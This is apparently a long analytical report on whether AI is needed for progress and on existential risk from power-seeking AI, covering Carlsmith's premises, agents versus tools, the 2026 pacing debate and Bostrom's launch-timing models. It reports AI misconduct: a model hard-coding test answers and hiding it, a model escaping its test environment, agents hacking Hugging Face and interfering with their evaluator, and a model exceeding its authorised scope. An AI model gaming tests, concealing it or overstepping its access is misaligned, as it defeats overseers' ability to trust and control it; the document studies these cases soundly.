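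### Why misaligned AI might seek power

An agent with almost any goal will do better if it has more resources, if nobody switches it off and if nobody changes its goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this point in 2008, and Bostrom developed it into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI that cleans a factory. It will clean more reliably if it can get the supplies it needs, even if it doesn't value power for its own sake. In Bostrom's more extreme example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into them, including people, because it can use their atoms and not because it hates them.

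Agents don't always have a strong reason to seek power. A weak agent would gain little by trying, and an agent that could achieve its goal quickly would have no use for great power. The danger comes from agents that are very capable, plan far ahead and want something that people don't want.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone who builds a superintelligence with methods like today's will produce one that wants things its developers didn't intend. Developers adjust billions of numbers in an AI system until it performs well, often without understanding why it does, rather than writing its goals into it. Evolution favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Training might likewise reward an AI for helping people but leave it wanting something that merely went along with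 helping people during training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to remake the world to get more of whatever it wants, and people to lose any fight to stop it.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the book's companion website, gives early examples of unintended behaviour. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code, and users reported that it hid this. An OpenAI model broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. These cases show that training can produce behaviour that neither developers nor users want. They are weaker evidence of lasting goals, since a model that cheats because cheating earned high scores in training may have no plans beyond the test.

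None of these steps is about whether progress requires AI. If human scientists had cured cancer and found a source of cheap, clean energy, and someone then built a superintelligence for entertainment, it could still have misaligned goals. In that case, it would have the same reasons to seek power as one built to cure cancer. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument a little differently, into claims about whether AI systems will know that they are AI systems, have misaligned goals, seek power and permanently disempower people. Those claims aren't about progress either.

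Critics mostly attack the same steps in the argument. An article in Persuasion, an online magazine, objects that intelligence is a subjective judgment, more like beauty than height, that self-improvement always levels off, and that machines will not develop goals of their own. The first objection barely weakens the argument, which requires only that machines be better than people at particular things, such as hacking or strategy. Self-improvement probably would level off, but it might do so far above human ability. The objection about goals is the most important, and nobody yet knows how far the odd behaviour of today's models will develop into long-term aims.

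Thompson accepts that a superintelligence might be misaligned and want more resources, but doubts that it would destroy us. He imagines one that wants zinc, which people own. If people can punish theft, it will buy the zinc. If they can't punish it but can flee to a rival superintelligence, it will steal less to keep them from leaving. Even if they can't leave, a patient superintelligence will take only part of what they produce, because ruined people produce nothing. And if it has no long-term stake in humanity, people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless it pays in advance.

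Thompson's argument usefully corrects the idea that a misaligned superintelligence would inevitably kill everyone, but it assumes that people remain worth keeping. If machines could use our land and energy to produce more zinc than we do, a patient superintelligence would have a reason to replace us. The argument therefore offers the least protection in a world where AI can do all the work, which is also where the sufficiency claim is strongest.

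### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability. The premises concern agents that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. These agents also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people. They need not match people at most intellectual work, so they could be dangerous before they counted as advanced AI.

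Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The last two columns are variations on Carlsmith's figures.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | With weaker incentives | With the first two premises certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such agents at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 40% | 100% |
| Safe agents are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 40% | 40% |
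| Some agents in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| This destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **2.6%** | **9.9%** |

Whether progress needs advanced AI most directly affects the premise that there will be strong incentives to build agents. If tool AI could provide most of what people want, developers might have less reason to build agents. Lowering the probability of strong incentives from 80% to 40% halves the overall probability without changing the other five premises.

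But showing that progress is possible without agents might not lower the 80%. Carlsmith compares AI to tables. Nobody wants a table to be flammable, but manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables if flammable wood is the cheapest material. Similarly, a company might choose an agent because it does research 20% more cheaply than people with good tools, even though the people could do it too. Carlsmith's premise therefore depends on the advantage claim, and lowering the 80% would require showing that agents offer little advantage.

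Carlsmith thinks that collections of specialised systems might do most of the valuable work, and that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if agents turned out not to be uniquely useful. He is also wary of assuming that a task needs planning just because people plan when they do it. In 2021 it was unclear whether the systems that wrote code planned at all, and self-driving cars managed with only a narrow picture of the world, though one might have expected both tasks to need planning.

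Weak incentives would not remove the risk, since someone might build a dangerous agent out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith also gives a shorter version of his argument that leaves out incentives. In it, the premise about the difficulty of building safe agents gets 35% instead of 40%. Together the two figures imply a probability of about 15% when incentives are weak, because

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%

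If the chance of strong incentives were only 40%, the 35% would fall to 25%, and the total would fall by less than a third instead of by half. This calculation relies heavily on two rough guesses, but it suggests that halving the total somewhat overstates the effect of weaker incentives.

Carlsmith told readers to treat all his numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high estimates for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

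Multiplying premises may also make the risk look too small. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks how to avoid a catastrophe, when it might be better to ask how to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Soares has a similar concern. If safety required five independent things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the chance of success would be only 33%. Carlsmith restated his argument as a list of ways things could go well and got about the same answer, though he admitted he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

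### What has happened since 2021

Events have largely borne out the premises that people can build such agents and have strong incentives to do so. AI agents now work for days at a time and have solved mathematical problems that human experts had failed to solve. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* recounts how, in July 2026, a swarm of agents tried to cheat on a test by hacking several companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Today's agents may not fully meet Carlsmith's definition, which requires systems that can do a task like scientific research almost entirely by themselves. But few people would still put the chance of such agents by 2070 as low as 65%, and companies already compete to sell the best agents they can make.

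If both premises are certain, the probabilities of the remaining four multiply to about 10%, as the last column of the table shows. The calculation then no longer depends on the necessity claim. Proving that people could have made the same progress another way does not lower the risk from agents they are already building, unless they stop as a result.

The early arrival of capable agents might change the other premises too, so the 10% is not a forecast. Carlsmith noted that 50 years would be a long time to learn how to make agents safe, but developers may have had only a few. On the other hand, he expected serious failures to give warning before any catastrophe, and the Hugging Face attack looks like one of these warnings. Nothing since 2021 has settled whether people will respond well enough. Power-seeking AI has caused nowhere near $1 trillion of damage, which Carlsmith equates to about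 six Hurricane Katrinas.

### Does the danger depend on an intelligence explosion?

Good's intelligence explosion would make the danger sudden. In November 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published findings on how much AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own index of AI ability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI, although human researchers still controlled the work.

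Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If they are right, most of Anthropic's progress must depend on something other than their labour, such as computing power for experiments. But they may have overestimated the effect, since the figure comes from interviews and informal polls.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) believes that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the earlier pace because of AI. She warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Outsiders can't check the underlying evidence well because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, as METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

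Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, questions how much this debate matters. He points out that in about three years AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody calls that an explosion. If that steady pace continues, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. People could then lose control of it even if it never improved explosively.

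Smith also argues that slowing AI development would delay an explosion but not prevent it. If companies halved their rate of progress, an explosion due in 2028 might come in 2030, and one due in 2032 might come in 2037. He thinks only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doubts that anyone could arrange that. He also does not expect safety research to keep up once an explosion begins.

Smith is right that the danger doesn't require explosive progress, and Carlsmith's calculation doesn't assume it. But the speed of progress affects the odds of recovering from mistakes. People can recall a faulty system, change the law and try again if AI improves over decades, but they may get only one or two chances if it improves over months. Smith allows that a slowdown might give safety research time to catch up if progress is steady, but not if it is explosive. So the debate over whether progress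 will be explosive, which he wants to move on from, matters a good deal in deciding whether a slowdown is worth trying.

Smith's views also show that beliefs about AI's danger can differ greatly from beliefs about its effect on growth. In Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, he wrote that superintelligence had in some sense arrived, but most people's lives had barely changed and productivity growth was decent but not amazing. He has nevertheless become much more worried about a catastrophe. Shapira interviewed him about this change of mind in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, and Smith attributed it partly to the rise of AI agents.

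### Could slow adoption limit the danger?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change the world only as fast as people and organisations adapt to it. They expect the change to be as large as the Industrial Revolution but to take decades. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote published on their website, Narayanan divides this change into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users experiment with the products, and finally whole industries reorganise around them.

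The last stage is the slowest. When electricity arrived, factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, but the results were disappointing. The larger gains came when they rearranged their factories around the assembly line, which took 40 years to learn. Narayanan thinks the equivalent change has barely begun even in software engineering, where workers adopted AI early.

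If people adopt AI slowly, its benefits and many of its dangers will also come slowly. Hospitals and armies don't have to hand over control to a system on the day a company releases it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI would have to prove itself in less important work before people trusted it with anything critical, which would give them time to find its faults. This is a good reply to scenarios in which a machine with a strange goal suddenly controls the world's factories.

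It is less convincing in two kinds of case. First, a misaligned agent that looked far enough ahead might behave well in unimportant work so that people would later trust it with more. Carlsmith suggests that such an agent could keep this up long after its release. Second, some dangers might not involve customers. A laboratory can adopt its own system within days, even if hospitals take 20 years. The Hugging Face attack took place during a test, and the models that METR studied at Anthropic sped up research before their release.

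Narayanan accepts that his framework might fail if AI began to improve itself and its future effects stopped resembling its past ones. He takes the possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it". Someone who agrees with him can expect the economic benefits and many of the risks to arrive gradually, whether or not the same benefits could have come from something other than AI.

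### Arguments that need AI to transform the economy

In his 2021 series of blog posts, which introduced PASTA, Karnofsky argues that this may be the most important century in human history. He makes part of his case without mentioning AI. If the world economy kept growing by 2% a year, in 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size, which is more than the likely number of atoms in our galaxy. Growth must therefore slow eventually, and people who live during rapid growth live at an unusual time.

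The rest of Karnofsky's case depends on the sufficiency claim. He argues that if AI automates research this century, centuries of further progress could follow within decades, perhaps including the spread of civilisation through the galaxy. Whoever controlled that process, human or machine, might determine what happens for a very long time. This argument would be little weaker if people could reach the same future without AI in 500 years, because AI could still settle the outcome before then. If emulated brains could set off the same rapid progress this century, the argument would be a little stronger.

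Concentration of power is a danger even if AI does exactly what its owners want. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. The coup attempt by Soviet hardliners in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Obedient AI systems would not refuse, so a small group that controlled enough of them might seize or keep power without much human support. Carlsmith leaves such cases out of his estimate, so the total risk from AI is larger than he calculated.

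A coup would require AI that could replace soldiers and officials, but not AI that speeds up growth. The danger that one country will dominate the world by outgrowing everyone else does depend on whether AI can bring explosive growth. Suppose a country starts with 10% of world output and AI makes it grow by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. It will produce half of world output in a little over nine years. If it grew by only 5% a year, this would take more than a century. Alternatives to AI would help other countries keep up only if they sped up growth almost as much.

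Some researchers fear that people could lose their influence gradually, without a coup or a sudden AI takeover. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors named this "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers. If AI did most of the work and generated most government revenue, institutions could neglect people without harming themselves. Alexander Wang, Meta's head of AI, seems to have had something similar in mind when he wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported.

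This would require AI to replace people across most of the economy, so it depends on sufficiency and wide adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is therefore a stronger objection to it than to the argument from misalignment. Denying that progress requires AI weakens it less. Even if a society could refuse to replace its workers and still hope for better medicines, a company that refused might lose its customers to a cheaper rival. Refusing would be easy only if the alternatives were nearly as cheap as AI or governments restricted all the competitors together.

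The table compares what each argument needs with what happens to it if transformative progress does not require advanced AI.

| Argument | What it needs | Effect of denying the necessity claim |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agents would seek power | Capable agents with unintended long-term goals | None |
| Carlsmith's estimate of the risk by 2070 | The same, plus strong incentives to build them, which rest on the advantage claim | None, unless agents also turn out to have little advantage |
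| AI could improve too fast for people to control | The sufficiency claim for AI research, though not for the whole economy | None |
| This may be the most important century | The sufficiency claim, with advanced AI arriving this century | Little, and another fast route would strengthen the argument |
| A small group could seize power | AI that can replace soldiers and officials | None |
| One country could outgrow all the others | The sufficiency claim, with much faster growth in that country | Weaker if rivals can keep up by other means |
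| People could gradually lose influence | The sufficiency claim, the advantage claim and wide adoption | Somewhat weaker, because refusing AI would cost society less |

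## Would advanced AI be built even if progress did not need it?

The motive to build advanced AI, like Carlsmith's premise about incentives, requires only the advantage claim. If AI agents could cut the time to develop a medicine from eight years to six, a drug company would have a reason to use them, because a rival might otherwise finish first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls joining the field in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually be "the most effective way" to speed up biomedical research, which allows that there could be other ways.

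The motive to build advanced AI can exist even where the world as a whole gains very little from it. A trading firm that reacts a few microseconds sooner takes profits from slower firms without making the economy much richer. RAND's growth gap between Tool World and Agent World is an estimate of what a whole economy would give up by doing without agents. A single company that gave them up might also lose its customers to competitors that used them.

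### The case that agents beat tools

In the early 2010s, Karnofsky suggested that general AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and shows it to the driver. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive. Karnofsky expected an AI that only showed its results to be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that people would go on to build agents anyway.

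Gwern's argument is partly economic. Drivers want directions only as a means of arriving. Keeping a person in charge also slows the work and may eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used software to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the software suggested. Gwern says that by about 2007 they were increasingly losing through human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

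Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions helps a system learn. For example, doctors who check a trial's results as they come in can often stop after treating a fraction of the patients a fixed plan would require. An AI that chooses its own data and experiments should likewise learn more from the same computing power. Since an agent can always limit itself to answering questions, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

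This last step shows that agents could match tools, but not how much better they would be. Gwern also uses "action" broadly enough to include a program's choice of which part of an image to examine. AlphaFold 2 makes internal choices of this kind but does not plan actions in the world. Tools can therefore get some of the benefits of choosing, which makes the economic argument the more convincing of the two.

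Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that if someone asks a tool AI for the best way to reach almost any goal with the resources at hand, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent. The AI is itself one of those resources, and it may be better at the job than anyone else. A commenter objected that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. But Google Maps considers only routes, and a tool that could consider any plan might well include its own conversion in the plan. Its users could still refuse, unless the conversion was a hidden side effect of a complicated plan.

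Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, goes furthest, arguing that once AI agents reach human level, they will beat teams of people with tools in every important competition. Agents can use the same tools, so the people on those teams would add nothing. Kokotajlo calls this an empirical claim and admits that he has no proof or decisive study. The claim would be false wherever people still contributed something that agents could not, such as legal responsibility or knowledge of what a client wants.

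### Could most of the intelligence stay in tools?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks this debate ties intelligence too closely to agency. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), he points out that a forklift would make him stronger than a champion who can carry 300 kilograms. He thinks language models supply intelligence in the same way. Companies use most of the computing power to train a model to predict text, which gives it no goals of its own. They can then turn it into an agent with some further training or a suitable prompt.

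On his blog, Windows on Theory (2023), Barak agrees with Gwern that agents are more useful, and he does not deny that people will build them. If many agents draw their intelligence from the same models, he expects them to compete with one another instead of one dominating the rest, though he adds that this might be no safer. His argument may even strengthen the motive to build agents, because a company that already has the expensive model can add agency cheaply. Since 2023, however, companies have put much more computing power into training models by trial and error on long tasks, so agency is no longer such a small addition to the model.

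In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (on his blog AI Prospects), Drexler, who proposed the services model, compares AI to an organisation. In a space programme, planners suggest designs, managers choose between them, separate teams carry out tasks with fixed budgets, and inspectors look for problems. Such programmes have reached the Moon without a single mind controlling the whole. AI systems could fill most of these roles while people chose the plans. A system with a limited task and budget would have no reason to gather endless resources, and rival critics and monitors would make it hard for the parts to conspire. Drexler accepts that an AI with an unlimited goal might seek power, but he thinks developers can avoid building one.

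In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as a collection of interacting services. Drexler and Gwern could both be right. Large projects may not need independent agents, but companies may still prefer them because every review by a manager or inspector takes time.

### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

Developers have mostly chosen to build agents. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and that Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to them. Their customers have been slower to adopt agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, while the share reporting any effect on operating profit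 stayed at 37%. These self-reported figures suggest that many firms are adopting agents in the hope of an advantage they have not yet measured.

Agents do much more inside AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a claim by OpenAI that its agents put in about three days of work for every day worked by its human researchers. Both figures are self-reported, and OpenAI's measures time rather than value. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Kokotajlo's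 prediction has therefore not yet come true even where agents do the most work.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed the harm AI agents can do. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that the agents also tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. In his newsletter One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick treats the attack as the best evidence that AI no longer always waits for someone to give it work.

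The attack is a problem for Drexler because it shows that a limited task is not enough to keep agents within bounds. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, which is a small example of seeking power in order to do a job better. However, the agents shared an aim, so the attack did not test the rest of Drexler's design, including his proposal that systems with opposing roles check one another.

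### The 2026 debate about pacing

In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Townhall. In August the two largest companies each paused some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a delay to the company's largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

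These pauses show that a company can slow down without waiting for its rivals, at least for a few weeks. They did not settle whether the models were safe. Rodriguez reports that outside testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was safe, partly because the model recognised about half of its tests as tests. OpenAI released it anyway. She also expects that a pause of the same length will put a company further behind in the future. If OpenAI stopped for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month, but a competitor whose AI did all its research might gain several months.

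Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused them of "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In January he had called substantial slowing "fundamentally untenable".

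Amodei proposed that each company give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek an agreement that includes authoritarian countries. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that even a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the danger, but he does not want a halt and opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States.

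Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, though he doubted that research itself would slow. Governments were less receptive. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", while China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The United States and China still agreed in late September to open a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and six technology companies also signed an accord on outside scrutiny, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

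That month OpenAI again paused training of its latest models after further incidents. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the clearest case so far of a company giving up a product because an agent was too hard to control.

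In November Amodei followed his essay with proposed principles for legislation. He also defended Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", in which a successful company's example pushes others towards safer practices. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this strategy requires Anthropic to race towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. Karpf (2026) doubts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that AI companies should regulate themselves at all, especially as Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes a similar tension at Musk's xAI, which has raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

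In Townhall, Thayer suggests redirecting the race towards medicine. He cites an estimate that developers spend less than 40% of their computing power on running their systems for useful work, and wants them to commit at least 75% to serving businesses, researchers and the public. He writes that Meta has already pledged to devote most of its computing power to serving people. Rodriguez also thinks today's models could transform science and medicine even if companies stopped building stronger ones.

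Raising users' share of a company's computing power from 40% to 75% would nearly double the amount available to them and cut the remaining share from 60% to 25%. But if the company's total computing power doubled every year, the 25% share would exceed what the 60% share originally provided in about 15 months. Thayer's plan would therefore need to limit the total too. He also hopes to cure cancer before Trump's term ends in January 2029, but clinical trials make that very unlikely, even with unlimited computing power.

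### Valuable technologies that societies restrained

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people exaggerate the force of economic incentives. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. If neglect could delay work on such a valuable drug for 11 years, deliberately slowing AI may be easier than it seems.

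Her examples of deliberate restraint include nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A infections killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. In the 1970s biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under agreed rules. Many countries have avoided editing the genes of human embryos without any treaty, although doing so might make those countries more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited embryos.

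These cases show that people do not always build whatever is valuable, but advanced AI may be harder to restrain. Gene editing would take decades to give a country smarter workers, whereas an AI company can sell an agent at once. Nuclear weapons may be a closer parallel where military power is at stake, and governments limited their spread only after several countries had built them. In some of Grace's cases, people also had substitutes. Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn gas, and doctors could treat strep infections with antibiotics. The suspension of DNA experiments is a better precedent for slowing AI than for banning it, since the work soon resumed.

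### How belief in the necessity claim affects coordination

Grace uses simple games to show that rivals may not be in an ordinary arms race. In one, two players each decide whether to build a dangerous AI. Building costs 1 unit. If only one player builds, that player takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, disaster follows with probability p, and then each player loses 10 units and no one takes anything.

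The game leaves out the progress that AI might bring. Suppose this progress is worth 10 units to each player if the world survives. If only advanced AI can bring it, a joint halt is worth 0. A player who breaks the halt can expect

19(1 − p) − 11p = 19 − 30p

and if both build, each can expect

9(1 − p) − 11p = 9 − 20p

If the same progress would happen without advanced AI, a joint halt is worth 10 instead of 0, and the other two values stay the same.

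| What the players believe | Each would break a joint halt if the risk is below | Both would prefer a race to a halt if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| Only advanced AI can bring progress | 63% | 45% |
| Progress will come anyway | 30% | Never |

The exact figures depend on invented stakes, but they illustrate how beliefs about progress affect players' willingness to agree to a halt. At a risk of 10%, each player would be tempted to cheat whether or not they thought progress required AI, so a halt would need inspections and penalties. Both players would want such an agreement if they expected progress without AI, but would refuse it, even with perfect enforcement, if they thought only AI could bring progress.

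In this game, once one player is building, the other does better by building too unless the risk is above 90%, whether or not it believes progress needs advanced AI. Persuading one company that progress doesn't need advanced AI would therefore do little to make it stop alone, but persuading all the main competitors could make them more willing to negotiate.

Amodei's September essay contains both kinds of obstacle. He writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. A worldwide agreement that inspectors could verify would address the worry about authoritarian powers, but people would still lose the benefits unless they could get them another way. Drexler is more hopeful because he expects AI to make the world so much richer that winning a larger share would matter less than protecting what everyone could gain. On his view,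 believing the sufficiency claim could also encourage cooperation, if the players trusted one another enough to share.

Other routes to progress would probably be slower, and later progress is worth less to people who may not live to see it. If the risk is 10%, a race is worth 7 units to each player, so both would still prefer a halt if the slower routes preserved more than 7 of the 10 units.

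## What would delay cost people alive today?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. If advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, waiting for safer AI would lead to more deaths, and people who are already old or ill might not live to benefit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tries to weigh these deaths against the danger of AI. He thinks launching superintelligence is more like risky surgery on a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make.

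He counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. Anyone who also cares about those generations will think extinction is much worse than his models imply. For people alive today, the cost of delay depends on how long they could expect to live without superintelligence, so the necessity claim matters more directly here than in arguments about how dangerous AI is or why companies build it.

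### A gamble on a much longer life

Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence might develop treatments that keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, who in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in any year. At that rate people would live for about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

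(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

At any risk below 97%, the average person could expect more years of life with a launch than without one. This compares only life expectancy. Bostrom does not recommend taking a 97% risk, and his later models are more cautious.

If medicine could give people L years without superintelligence, the limit in this model would be 1 − L/1,400. With 400 years, the limit would be 71%, so launching superintelligence at any risk below that would still increase life expectancy. For the limit to fall to 10%, medicine without superintelligence would have to give people 1,260 years, nearly as many as the 1,400 with it.

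The limit is so high because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40. If superintelligence had only a one-in-ten chance of curing ageing and otherwise left remaining life expectancy at 40 years, the average would still be 176 years and the limit 77%. Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence doesn't solve ageing and only raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60. The limit is then 33%, or 17% if other medicine could provide 10 of those 20 extra years. The argument for accepting a very high risk therefore needs a strong sufficiency claim about medicine as well as a necessity claim.

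### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Most people who want to delay superintelligence want a temporary delay to make it safer, so Bostrom uses his later models to examine how long to wait.

Let m0 and m1 be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch and after a successful one, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of life before and after. The discount rate ρ (rho) measures how much less people care about a benefit for each year they wait for it. Let P be the chance that launching now would kill everyone, and suppose safety research reduces P at a rate of s a year.

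For someone who lives to see it, a successful launch is worth

V = q1 / (m1 + ρ)

With no discounting and no change in the quality of life, this is simply 1,400 years. Now suppose everyone waits one more year. They gain a year of ordinary life, worth q0. They also gain a safer launch, since the risk falls by sP, and this is worth sPV. On the other hand, a share m0 of them die before the launch, and the rest value it less by ρ because it comes later. Together these losses come to (m0 + ρ)(1 − P)V. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains no longer exceed the losses:

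q0 + sPV = (m0 + ρ)(1 − P)V

Solving for P gives the risk at which to launch:

P = [m0 + ρ − (q0/q1)(m1 + ρ)] / (s + m0 + ρ)

This is Bostrom's timing rule in slightly different notation. If the risk is already below this level, the best time to launch is now.

Suppose life expectancy is 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, with no discounting and no change in quality of life. If safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, that would take about nine years. If research reduced the risk by only 5% a year, the wait would still be about nine years, but the risk at launch would be 32%. At 1% a year, people would launch immediately, because too many of them would die while the risk slowly fell. If the risk halved every year, they would wait only about four years, since most of the danger would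 be gone by then.

Bostrom also finds that an early launch is better when safety research is either very fast or very slow, and that the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the risk starts very high and research is slow.

However, safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and get its help. He imagines very fast progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, followed by a long slowdown as the easier problems run out. If so, a year of delay after AGI exists improves safety more than a year of delay beforehand. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

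He also models safety tests that a dangerous system often fails and a fairly safe one usually passes. The best policy in this model is to launch soon after repeated passes and to keep working after failures. In most of his scenarios, this policy leads to a launch within a year or two of AGI, unless the system started out very dangerous.

All these models assume that people can choose the launch date. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. For example, AI development might move to secret military projects, or better chips might accumulate during the pause and make progress more sudden afterwards.

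### If other medicine made people live longer

The timing rule also shows how much longer people should wait if medicine improves without superintelligence. The table compares life expectancies of 40 and 400 years without superintelligence. Its figures are new calculations from the rule, not taken from Bostrom's paper. They assume that the risk falls by 10% a year and that people would live 1,400 years after a successful launch.

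| Discount rate | Life after launch | Launch at this risk if people have 40 years | Launch at this risk if people have 400 years | Extra years of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same quality | 19% | 2% | 24 |
| 3% | Same quality | 16% | 1% | 25 |
| None | Twice as good | 20% | 2% | 22 |
| 3% | Twice as good | 26% | 13% | 7 |

The last column assumes that today's risk is above the higher of the two launch risks. If today's risk were 10%, for example, people with 40 years left would launch immediately in every row. People with 400 years left would wait about 17 years in the first row but would still launch immediately in the last row.

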